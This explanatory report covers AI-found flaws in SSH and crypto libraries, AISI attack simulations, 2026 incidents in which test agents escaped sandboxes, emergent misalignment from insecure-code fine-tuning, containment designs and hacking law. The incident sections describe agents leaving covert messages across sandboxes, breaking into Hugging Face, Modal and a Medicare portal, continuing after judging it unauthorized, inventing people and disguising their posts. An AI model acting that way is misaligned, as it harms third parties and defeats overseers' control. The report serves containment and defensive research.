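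The researchers told 33 makers of SSH software about Terrapin before publishing it, and 28 had released patches by February 2024. The patches add a rule called strict key exchange. *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning* (2025) explains that this rule forbids optional messages during the opening phase of a connection. Both computers have to support the rule, so it doesn't protect a patched client that connects to an unpatched server.

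No AI system is publicly known to have found a flaw of this kind in SSH. The compression attack of October 2026 is similar to Terrapin, but it was described by two of the researchers who discovered Terrapin.

The closest AI-assisted result concerns a much younger protocol, Agent2Agent, which AI agents use to find each other and delegate tasks. *A2ABreak* (2026) uses a language model to turn the protocol's written specification into a formal map of 37 states and 76 transitions. The researchers then searched this map for ways to attack the protocol without breaking its rules, and found 11 new vulnerabilities. Expert reviewers confirmed about 73% of the method's findings. A language model given only the specification produced no confirmed findings. This suggests that the method's success depended largely on the formal map, though a stronger model might need less help. No one had systematically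 analyzed Agent2Agent's security before, whereas experts have studied SSH for more than 25 years.

Agents can reproduce some known protocol attacks. For *ProtoArena*, Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 80 small networks to test agents, each open to an attack that depends on how several components interact. Most of the attacks came from published research. The networks covered TLS, email, the domain name system (DNS) and other systems, but not SSH. The agents could communicate with the running components but couldn't read their source code.

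The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 48.8% of the tasks when given an explanation of the attack and step-by-step guidance, and in 12.5% when told only which effect to achieve and which parts of the network it could reach. Finding a new attack like Terrapin would be more like the harder condition, except that SSH's specification and much of its software are public, so an agent could study them for weeks before accessing a network.

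### Flaws in cryptographic libraries

Most programs that use AES call a cryptographic library, a shared collection of encryption code, instead of implementing AES themselves. A mistake in one popular library can therefore affect thousands of programs.

In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in the world's most popular cryptography libraries, in code that implemented algorithms and protocols such as TLS, AES-GCM and SSH. Some of the bugs would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt traffic. All the bugs were programmers' mistakes, so they are not evidence about the strength of AES.

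The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and asked the model to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same bug repeatedly, they assigned each agent a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Each agent read the code, ran the program to test for suspected bugs, and wrote a report. Another agent then checked whether the bug was real and interesting.

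There is little public evidence on SSH. Carlini and colleagues don't name the SSH library, describe the flaw or give its severity. Two of the three library flaws they considered most important had no patch yet. The third, which became public that day, let an attacker bypass a certificate check. They published a cryptographic fingerprint of their report on each of the three flaws, so others can later confirm that the reports existed in April.

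Mistakes in encryption code are also harder to confirm than the memory errors that made up most of the model's other discoveries. A memory error can crash the program, and a standard tool detects it reliably. A library that accepts a forged certificate keeps running, so someone has to compare its behavior with the specification.

The findings in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, are better documented. A security team used its own AI system to find all 12 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL fixed in its January 2026 release. According to *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), three dated from 1998–2000, although other teams had audited the code for two decades and tested it with random inputs for millions of processor hours. The AI system also wrote the accepted patches for five of the 12.

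The finders acknowledge in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* that ten of the 12 flaws were of low severity. TechRadar's *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers mass of OpenSSL vulnerabilities* describes several that only crash a program or use up its memory. One low-severity flaw affected encryption. When a program used AES in a mode called OCB, OpenSSL could leave the last bytes of a message unencrypted and unprotected against tampering. OpenSSH can use OpenSSL for its cryptography, but many of the flaws were in features that SSH doesn't need, such as TLS and certificate files.

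Heavily checked code can still hold up well. In May 2026, the developers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into a huge number of devices, received a report from a Mythos scan of 178,000 lines of their code. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the scan found one vulnerability and no problems in the core code for web connections and TLS.

### Bugs in OpenSSH

OpenSSH's developers now receive so many security reports from AI models and their users that they have decided to release updates more often for the time being, instead of saving up fixes for the next planned version. They announced this with version 10.5 in August 2026 and repeated it with version 10.6 in October.

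The number of reports was one reason. Another was that the developers had seen several cases in which an AI tool found a security bug and a different researcher later found it independently. They concluded that attackers could probably find these bugs too. By November they had seen AI agents rediscover bugs within hours, according to the announcement that Hansteen reproduces.

Rediscovery also makes each fix more valuable. If searchers keep finding the same few bugs, fixing one probably removes a bug that an attacker would have used. A fix would hardly hinder attackers if the program had almost endless bugs and every searcher found different ones.

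The developers welcome AI reports, especially when a person has checked them and proposed a fix. But they found that many describe bugs that don't affect security under realistic assumptions about the attacker. An Anthropic researcher reported one such bug in the program that creates keys. It can't occur outside a test setup, but version 10.5 fixes it. The same researcher suggested that the server check whether it accepts a type of key before processing the key, so that someone who hasn't logged in can reach less of the code.

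Other fixes in the two versions concern the protection of keys and credentials:

- OpenSSH has a helper program that keeps a user's private keys ready for use. Users can let a remote machine use the helper and restrict what it may do with the keys. Under some conditions, the remote machine could get around these restrictions.
- The server could keep credentials from a failed login and expose them after a later successful one, as Markovic (2026) reports in *OpenSSH 10.6 enables a post-quantum signature algorithm, so experimental keys need replacing*.

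In both cases an intruder could misuse someone's credentials without breaking the encryption. The developers don't say which of the fixed bugs AI models found, so we can't count those from the releases.

The most serious OpenSSH bug of the autumn was SSHole, a password flaw from November. OpenSSH credits the report to Özgün Kültekin of the company Wakefield. TWiT's *OpenSSH "SSHole" Vulnerability* (2026), a podcast summary, states that AI agents helped find the flaw, but OpenSSH's announcement doesn't confirm this.

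### Turning a bug into a break-in

Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux's kernel, the core of the operating system, that someone could trigger over a network. Even after several thousand scans, it couldn't use any of them to break in remotely, because the kernel has several layers of defense. It did combine two to four flaws at a time to give an ordinary user of a machine full control over it.

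Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities in FreeBSD, another operating system, and write attacks that would show how serious they were. Several hours later, it had found a 17-year-old flaw in a file-sharing service unrelated to SSH and written an attack that gave a stranger on the internet full control of the machine. The attack added the intruder's public key to the list of SSH keys that the administrator's account accepts. The intruder could then log in like any administrator, and SSH would correctly verify the signature and encrypt the session.

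Models are getting much better at turning known flaws into working attacks. Anthropic gave two models the same flaws in the Firefox browser, which a newer version had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. These attacks targeted the browser's JavaScript engine, and an attacker would still have had to get past the browser's other protections.

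Known bugs are a danger too, because a published fix shows attackers where to look. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities. It picked 40 that looked usable, set the rest aside without trying them, and wrote successful attacks for more than half of the 40.

A fix for SSHole, an authentication bypass in OpenSSH, was available from the start, but the attacks showed how little time administrators may have to install one. *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting the flaw within nine hours of its disclosure. *Hackers Exploiting 'SSHole' Authentication Bypass in OpenSSH* (Arghire, 2026) attributes the first attempts to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and to criminals who use other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency.

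Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations before models with similar abilities became widely available. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) announced wider access to the successor model and a $35 million fund for open-source security.

The bottleneck is repairing the vulnerabilities that models find. When Carlini and colleagues published their assessment in April, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, since Anthropic had professionals check the most severe reports before sending them, to avoid swamping volunteer developers. In a sample of 198 reports, they gave 89% the same severity rating as the model. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run,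 because they can fix bugs before releasing code, but think attackers could have the advantage in the short term.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Real intrusions usually take many steps, and the attacker may use a different weakness at each one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether agents can complete a whole attack. Its simulation "The Last Ones" is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

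AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system, because it got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers.

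AISI published newer results on 13 May. A later version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Tokenfeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design*. *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* adds that GPT-5.5 came close to taking over a corporate network on its own. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in July and that some agents took unsanctioned actions.

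Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that finishes three times out of ten could have a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and one that finishes six times could have a rate from about 26% to 88%. The rise from three to six could be luck, though the first successes on Cooling Tower make it more likely that the improvement is real.

The simulations are also easier than many real networks because they have no defenders who respond to an attack, and an agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. Defenders could make a large difference in an attack this long. If they had only a 5% chance of noticing and stopping each step, an agent that made no mistakes would get through all 32 steps with probability 0.95³², or about 19%. This number is only an illustration, since real steps differ in how visible they are and a careful agent could try to avoid detection. AISI concludes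 only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. It plans to add active defenders to future tests.

AISI doesn't report how often agents used stolen passwords or keys, so the completion rates don't measure how well agents steal or use them. These skills would be worth measuring separately, because stolen credentials let an attacker defeat SSH without exploiting any flaw in it. A test could record how many planted keys an agent finds, how many it recognizes as useful, and how many other machines it enters with them. Coding agents make this kind of attack easier when they write keys and passwords into programs or skip SSH's identity check.

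A software update doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen key. The server will accept the key until someone removes it from its list of authorized keys, and a login with it looks much like one by its owner. AISI recommends strict access controls and thorough logs alongside regular updates. Logs are particularly useful against stolen keys because an unfamiliar address or an odd hour may be the only sign that someone other than the owner is logging in.

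## How can a test be built so that nobody outside it is harmed?

In a contained test, everything an agent can reach belongs to the researchers and exists only for the test. Most security tests of AI agents aim for this, but in 2026 agents at several organizations got into other people's systems. The organizations have since explained much of what went wrong.

### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

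In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack flawed software. An agent solves a task by exploiting a program and retrieving a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI had left out the filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers.

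The test machines had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), points out that this connection meant the environment was never truly sealed off.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May, when agents in training runs began leaving each other messages in the software service. Later that month, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled an outage of the service in early July didn't realize how much the agents were communicating, so OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its tests. By 8 July agents had internet access again. On 9 July one of them took control of an application that a customer was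 running on Modal, a cloud platform. Starting on 11 July, a large group of agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's own alarm went off eight days later.

Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had collaborated, and about 700 took part in the attack.

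Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and told the police, all before it knew whose agents were responsible. Stanciuc's *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (2026) adds that Modal's chief technology officer confirmed that an account there was compromised, so the Hugging Face and Modal cases came from the same test.

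Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause of the incident. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Most of the agents had already got the right flag by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face, often for days, because they had read that the grader also checked how an agent obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the additional attacks couldn't have raised their scores.

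OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the break-in at Hugging Face as the most severe case of its kind that the company has found. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. It now requires monitoring of its strongest models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. If this monitoring had been in place in July, the security team would have received an alert more than a day before the break-in.

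#### Two tests by outside evaluators

AISI's agents could reach the internet without escaping, because the institute had given them access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut everything down within about an hour.

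Claude Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The nine runs aren't independent evidence, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Errors in some prompts also led agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution, but agents went out of bounds even in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI now requires a justification for internet access in its tests and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

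OpenAI (2026) described a simpler problem at the company Irregular on 4 August. Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The fictional target in one task happened to have the same name as a real domain, and the model broke into the real website. Irregular paused the tests, and the site's owner and other affected parties have been notified.

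#### The Australian Medicare portal

The Medicare case is different because the agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorization "during internal training and evaluation" in June. According to officials cited in Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), the agent was working on a health research task. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files on a statistics portal.

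An OpenAI model accessed an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, and OpenAI told the responsible agency twelve weeks later, on 10 September. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). An OpenAI executive apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in October. New monitoring lets OpenAI's staff stop training at once if a model misuses the internet, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

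### A contained test, step by step

Large studies need containment even if agents rarely misbehave. If an agent goes out of bounds in 1% of runs, the probability that this happens at least once in 300 runs is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A small pilot offers little reassurance, since 30 runs without an incident are compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

Each step in the following design prevents a particular kind of harm:

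1. The researchers attack only systems that they own or have built, which protects everyone else's. Fictional targets get names that nobody can register, such as names ending in .test, which internet standards reserve for this purpose. Irregular's agent could not have confused such a target with a real website.
2. They create all keys, passwords and data for the test, so an agent has no real secrets to leak or misuse. Their own SSH keys and cloud credentials stay off the test machines.
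3. The test network has no route to the outside, which prevents attacks on strangers and uploads of dangerous files. The researchers install all the software in advance. Straiker, a company that secures AI agents, warns that any service an agent can reach may become a relay to a wider network. If the model runs on an AI company's servers, a separate control program exchanges text with it and passes its commands to the test machine, which then needs no connection of its own. Before the first run, someone checks from inside that every attempt to reach the internet fails.
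4. Permissions are narrow, so that a mistake can't spread to the researchers' other systems or to other runs. Every run has its own machines and no shared storage where agents could leave messages. Credentials open only one resource and expire quickly. Virtual machines are safer than containers, because containers share the kernel of the computer they run on, and Mythos Preview has already combined kernel flaws to take over Linux machines.
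5. The control program limits time and spending. This prevents runaway bills and also long searches for ever riskier routes. The agents that drove the Hugging Face attack used an exceptionally large amount of computation. A tight limit can make a model look weaker than it is, so researchers should report the limit along with the score.
6. Logs record every command, message and connection, so that the researchers can discover any harm and know whom to warn. The logs belong on a machine that the agent can't reach. When someone challenged the agent's code in the AISI case, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Logs also protect the results, and CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, tells evaluators to search them actively for cheating.
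7. A person can stop the run at any time, before a small deviation turns into a long attack. Nobody can read thousands of actions as they happen, so software has to raise the alarm. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Someone also has to approve a restart, which should wait until the cause is clear.
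8. The researchers destroy the environment afterwards, including backups and saved copies of the machines. Otherwise another agent or a person could find working attack programs in it. The logs and results go into separate encrypted storage.

Clear instructions help but can't replace any of these steps. AISI's prompt named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several that were off limits. At OpenAI, some agents refused to take part in attacking Hugging Face, but others wrote that it was probably unauthorized and then continued. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software of ordinary ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Even at that lower rate, a company that runs many thousands of tests would still see some attacks.

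The task should allow an agent to give up. OpenAI has started to reward models in training for recognizing a broken or impossible task and stopping. An outside researcher can't retrain the model but can accept "no solution found" as a valid answer and check beforehand that the other tasks are solvable.

### Why ciphers are easier to contain than servers

Containment makes an intrusion test less realistic. Human attackers look up documentation and download tools online, which an agent in a sealed network cannot do, and a network with a few machines gives the agent less to work with than a real company's network would. AISI accepted the risk of internet access for this reason.

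An agent that studies a cipher loses much less from isolation. It needs the specification, mathematical software and computing power, all of which a sealed machine can provide. In a security game like those of Fluri and colleagues, the finished attack script communicates only with the challenger, and any key it recovers was made for that game and has never protected anything. Attacking weakened ciphers is safer still, because people don't encrypt files or connections with four-round AES.

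The agent that writes the script still needs the same containment as any other agent. It can run programs while it looks for an attack, and a model that can break out of a hacking test has the same skills when the test is mathematical. The GPT model that took over the challenger program in an early version of the benchmark had been given a cryptanalysis problem. Researchers can prevent such a takeover by keeping the agent and the challenger on separate machines and running the final script on a third machine after the agent has stopped.

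A sandbox cannot contain what researchers learn. A private SSH server runs the same OpenSSH code as public servers, so a new flaw found on it exists on them too. Researchers found the flaws in SpoC and KINDI in a contained test of full-strength schemes, and those flaws would have been dangerous if anyone had relied on the schemes. OpenAI's test produced dangerous knowledge by accident when the agents, in getting out, found unknown flaws in the software service, a commercial product that other companies also use. OpenAI had to report the flaws to the product's maker.

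If the model runs on an AI company's servers, a record of any discovery may exist there before the researchers have read it. Before the first run, they should therefore decide who may see the results, which findings would stop the study, and whom they would tell first.

### Three worked designs

The numbers in these designs are examples, and a real study would choose them according to its budget and the precision it needs.

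#### Do agents write scripts that skip SSH's identity check?

The researchers write 400 different task descriptions, such as one for copying a nightly backup to a server. Half of the descriptions include a sentence asking for secure code. A coding agent writes a script for each description inside a sealed virtual machine.

The sealed network also contains two SSH servers, a genuine one and an impostor with a different host key. Each script runs once against each server, with a password made up for the test. A good script completes the job on the genuine server and refuses to connect to the impostor. A script fails if it accepts both servers, which is insecure, or refuses both, which makes it useless.

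The test machine must have the genuine server's public key on its list of known keys. A new virtual machine's list is empty, so without this step a secure script would refuse to connect even to the genuine server, and the study would wrongly count the script as a failure.

Running the scripts avoids a scanner's false alarms. With 200 scripts in each group, the researchers can estimate each failure rate to within about seven percentage points. The remaining hazard is the insecure scripts themselves, and nobody should put them where others might mistake them for working examples.

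#### Can an agent get into a private SSH server?

This study needs three virtual machines on a sealed network: one for the agent, one for the SSH server, and one for files that an employee might have left lying around. The researchers prepare four versions of the network and run the agent 25 times on each:

| Version | Weakness | What a successful login would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A guessable password | The agent can exploit a careless choice |
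| 2 | A private key in a shared folder | The agent can find a key and recognize its use |
| 3 | An old SSH version with a known, repaired flaw | The agent can use a published bug |
| 4 | None known | A new flaw, or a mistake in the test |

The agent succeeds if it reads a random string, new for each run, from a file on the server. The separate versions show which layer failed, unlike a single success rate for a complicated network.

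The fourth version needs the most care, because it is probably impossible, and impossible tasks preceded the worst behavior in the OpenAI case. The researchers therefore tell the agent that some servers may have no weakness and that a report of failure counts as a correct answer. If the agent gets in, the run stops and a person examines the logs. Nobody tries the method on a server outside the test. If the agent fails all 25 times, its true success rate could still be as high as 11%, so the result wouldn't prove that the server is secure.

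#### How many rounds of AES can an agent break?

The agent writes a script on a sealed machine that has the AES specification and mathematical software. A challenger on another machine picks a random 128-bit key and encrypts up to 2²⁰ texts (about 17 megabytes) chosen by the script, using four, five or six rounds of AES. To win, the script must return the correct key ten times in a row, with a new key each time.

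The time limit can rule out attacks that work. The best six-round attack takes about 2⁴⁰ steps, or about three hours on a processor that runs 100 million steps a second. A script limited to two hours on that processor would fail even if it used the best attack. The data limit could also rule out good attacks, so the researchers should compare both limits with the published attacks before they start.

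The researchers also include the full ten rounds as a control. If an attack succeeded there, the key would almost certainly have leaked, for instance through an error in the challenger program. The researchers would stop the study, have someone else write a new challenger, and run the script again with a new key on a clean machine. They would have a real break of AES only if the script still worked, and by then very few people should know about it.

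### Insecure code as training data

A collection of insecure programs can do harm even if nobody runs them. In the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on about 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code without mentioning that it contained a vulnerability. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI.

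The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, sometimes writing that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice to a user who was bored. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or attitudes. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is a better guide to how common the behavior was.

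Two comparisons help explain the effect. A model trained on secure code showed no misalignment. A model trained on the same insecure code almost never showed any when the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for the code for a security class. The vulnerable code was identical, so the harm depended on the assistant giving it to someone who hadn't asked for it. One plausible explanation is that training on unrequested insecure code strengthens a general tendency to act against the user.

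Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost none without it, so an ordinary safety test could miss the problem. Models trained on 500 examples of insecure code were less misaligned than those trained on 6,000, even with repeated passes through the smaller set.

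Later work confirmed the effect and extended it beyond code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. Insecure code had a weaker effect in their open models, producing about 6% misaligned answers and many incoherent ones. A team at OpenAI also reproduced the effect and largely reversed it with further training on a few hundred good examples.

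These results are no reason to stop collecting insecure code, which security researchers need to test scanners and train repair tools. Public code already contains many mistakes, and the experiments didn't test the effect of adding a few thousand bad examples to a huge training set. The clearer danger is that someone will fine-tune a model on such a collection, perhaps because its files look like ordinary pairs of requests and solutions.

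The way researchers store and release a dataset can reduce that danger:

- They label every example as insecure and keep the explanation and the corrected version in the same file. This makes accidental misuse less likely, and the security-class experiment suggests that honest context also makes the training less harmful.
- They keep the files out of any folder from which a training program collects data automatically.
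- They publish the dataset as an encrypted archive, possibly with the password next to it. This doesn't stop a determined person but keeps out most programs that gather text from the web.
- They release the task descriptions, test programs and summary results openly, since other researchers can use these to repeat the study without the insecure answers.
- Anyone who does fine-tune a model on the data tests it on unrelated questions as well as on code, and doesn't put it into service as an assistant.

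The script study above would produce at most 400 insecure examples, fewer than the smaller set that Betley and colleagues tried. A public collection of examples from many such studies could easily exceed 6,000.

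## Which tests does the law allow?

In the United States, Britain and the European Union, people may generally write insecure code and attack ciphers on their own computers. Legal risk begins when a test reaches a computer, an account or a message that belongs to someone else. Under most computer-crime laws, the legality of such a test depends on whether it was authorized, so a command that is ordinary maintenance on one server can be a crime on another.

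| Test | Usual position | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating insecure code on one's own machine | Lawful | Supplying attack programs that others are likely to misuse |
| Attacking a cipher on paper or in a sandbox | Lawful | Unlocking someone's copyrighted work, or sending certain tools abroad |
| Attacking one's own SSH server | Lawful | Other people's accounts or data on the server |
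| Testing on a rented cloud | Lawful within the provider's rules | Reaching the provider's systems or another customer's |
| Touching a third party's server or traffic | Often a crime without permission | The owner's consent, or a national exception for researchers |

These are general positions. They are not legal advice, which would have to take account of the details of a particular study.

### What counts as unauthorized access

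The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed the first version in 1984 to protect computers that belonged to the government or held financial or national security data. The law now covers any computer used in interstate or foreign communication, which in practice means almost every computer on the internet.

Victims can sue under the CFAA as well as report a crime. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said that a company suing under the main provision has to prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Prosecutors don't have to prove a loss for the basic offense. A private plaintiff can count the cost of responding to an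 intrusion as a loss, so even an intruder who breaks nothing may be sued.

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use for his job. The Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. It held that people exceed their authorized access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. People who are entitled to open a file do not exceed their access by opening it for a bad reason.

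An employee who reads files on an SSH server for a purpose that company policy forbids probably doesn't violate the CFAA if the employee's own account can open those files. Logging in with an administrator's private key found in a shared folder probably does violate it. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether a contract or written policy can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

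Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* (CMA) is broader. A person commits the basic offense by making a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing they have no permission. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, cause damage or get past a password. NCC Group, a British security company that campaigns for reform, says the law bans all unauthorized access, whatever the motive.

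A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access without right if the intruder gets past a security measure, at least when the case isn't minor. They must also punish serious interference with systems and data. The preamble excludes people without criminal intent, such as a tester whom a company has hired to check its defenses. But national laws can be stricter than the directive.

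### Generating insecure code on one's own machine

None of these laws makes writing bad code a crime. A researcher who asks an agent for 400 backup scripts and runs them against made-up servers doesn't access anyone else's computer.

Attack programs, such as those in SecureVibeBench, need more care. Under the CMA, it is an offense to make or supply a program intending it to be used for a computer crime, or to supply one believing it is likely to be used that way. The EU directive covers programs designed mainly for such crimes, but only if their maker or distributor intends that use. The US has no general ban on writing attack programs, but anyone who knowingly helps with another person's attack can be guilty of aiding it.

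A researcher who keeps test programs in a sealed environment does not intend criminals to use them and has little reason to expect that they will. This is harder to argue for a researcher who posts a working attack on a popular product online before a fix exists. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) lists publishing code that may be misused as a separate risk.

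Insecure code can also create liability once people use it. If a researcher puts a flawed web application online and it leaks visitors' data, the visitors could sue and a data-protection authority could investigate, even though the researcher never attacked anything.

### Attacking a cipher on paper or in a sandbox

Computer-crime law hardly applies to testing a cipher in a sandbox, where the only data at risk belongs to the researchers. AES is a public standard, so Claude didn't need its designers' permission to attack the seven-round version.

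#### Digital locks

Copyright law can restrict tests on encryption that protects someone else's work. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998, bans getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, even for people who own the copy. Blu-ray discs, for example, use AES to protect films. Researchers may test attacks on AES using random texts, but decrypting a film to demonstrate an attack could violate the DMCA.

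The DMCA has an exception for encryption research, which applies under four conditions:

- The researcher obtained the encrypted copy lawfully.
- The research requires breaking the protection.
- The researcher made a good-faith effort to get permission first. The copyright owner doesn't have to agree.
- The work doesn't infringe copyright or violate another law, such as the CFAA.

A court also considers whether the researcher works in the field or has suitable training, shares the findings in a way that advances knowledge, and informs the copyright owner. It is unclear how the training factor applies when an AI model supplies the expertise. The person who supervised Claude's attack on HAWK, for instance, was not an expert on lattices.

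A separate, temporary exemption covers good-faith security research on computer programs, including programs on a device the researcher lawfully acquired. The US Copyright Office reviews such exemptions every three years, and a new review began in 2026. disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, notes in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) that the exemption expressly does not protect against other laws, including the CFAA.

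In the 2024 review, researchers asked for a further exemption to test generative AI systems for bias and other harmful behavior. The Copyright Office recommended against it, finding that the obstacles the researchers described, such as suspended accounts, came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, so a DMCA exemption wouldn't remove them. The decision didn't establish a general rule on whether bypassing a model's safeguards violates the DMCA.

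#### Export controls

The United States, Britain and the EU also restrict exports of systems designed to defeat cryptography and recover keys, passwords or readable text. Their export control lists follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on military goods and on technology with both civilian and military uses. A tool that extracts keys from encrypted disks could therefore need an export license. In the US, giving controlled source code to a foreign colleague can count as an export even if both people are in the country.

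Published research is mostly exempt, so a private copy of an attack program can be subject to stricter rules than a public one. A researcher may need to check the rules before showing a dangerous unpublished result to a few foreign experts. Even for published work, the US requires notice to the government for some encryption source code.

### Attacking one's own SSH server

Owners can authorize attacks on their own servers. Access gained by guessing the password, stealing a key the owner planted, or exploiting an old version of OpenSSH is then authorized under the CFAA, the CMA and the EU directive.

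Establishing who can give permission is harder. A professor who administers a university server doesn't own it, and a colleague with an account can't consent on behalf of the university. Permission has to come from someone with the power to grant it and has to cover the methods the agent might use. Permission to test passwords, for example, wouldn't obviously cover an attack on the operating system.

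If a server holds other users' email or files, an agent that gets in could read their private messages, and the owner's consent may not cover that. A test server with invented users avoids the problem.

Buying a device doesn't remove every restriction on studying it. For example, an SSH product's license may forbid taking its software apart. OpenSSH is simpler to study because its license lets anyone read, change and test the code. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal reforms in Germany that cover trade-secret and copyright law as well as five sections of the criminal code.

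### Testing on a rented cloud

A cloud customer controls the virtual machine they rent, but the provider owns the hardware and network it runs on, so the customer may run only the attacks the provider allows. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers test their own machines without asking first, but ban some methods, such as flooding a server with traffic.

After *Van Buren*, it is unsettled whether a customer violates the CFAA just by ignoring such a rule. Either way, the provider could close the account or sue for breach of contract. An agent that breaks out of its virtual machine and reads another customer's data is a much clearer case of a violation, because it enters an area closed to the customer.

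Permission from one party may not be enough. OpenAI's agent took over a customer's application on Modal. That customer could have agreed to a test of the application, but not to an attack on Modal's platform or on other customers. A provider's permission to test its platform also doesn't cover reading what its customers store there.

Cloud providers also reassign addresses, so a script that connects to last week's address may reach a stranger's server today. A researcher who honestly believed the server was still theirs probably wouldn't commit the basic British offense, which requires knowing that the access is unauthorized. In the US, the same belief would be a strong argument against a charge of intentional unauthorized access. But the researcher would have to stop as soon as the mistake became clear.

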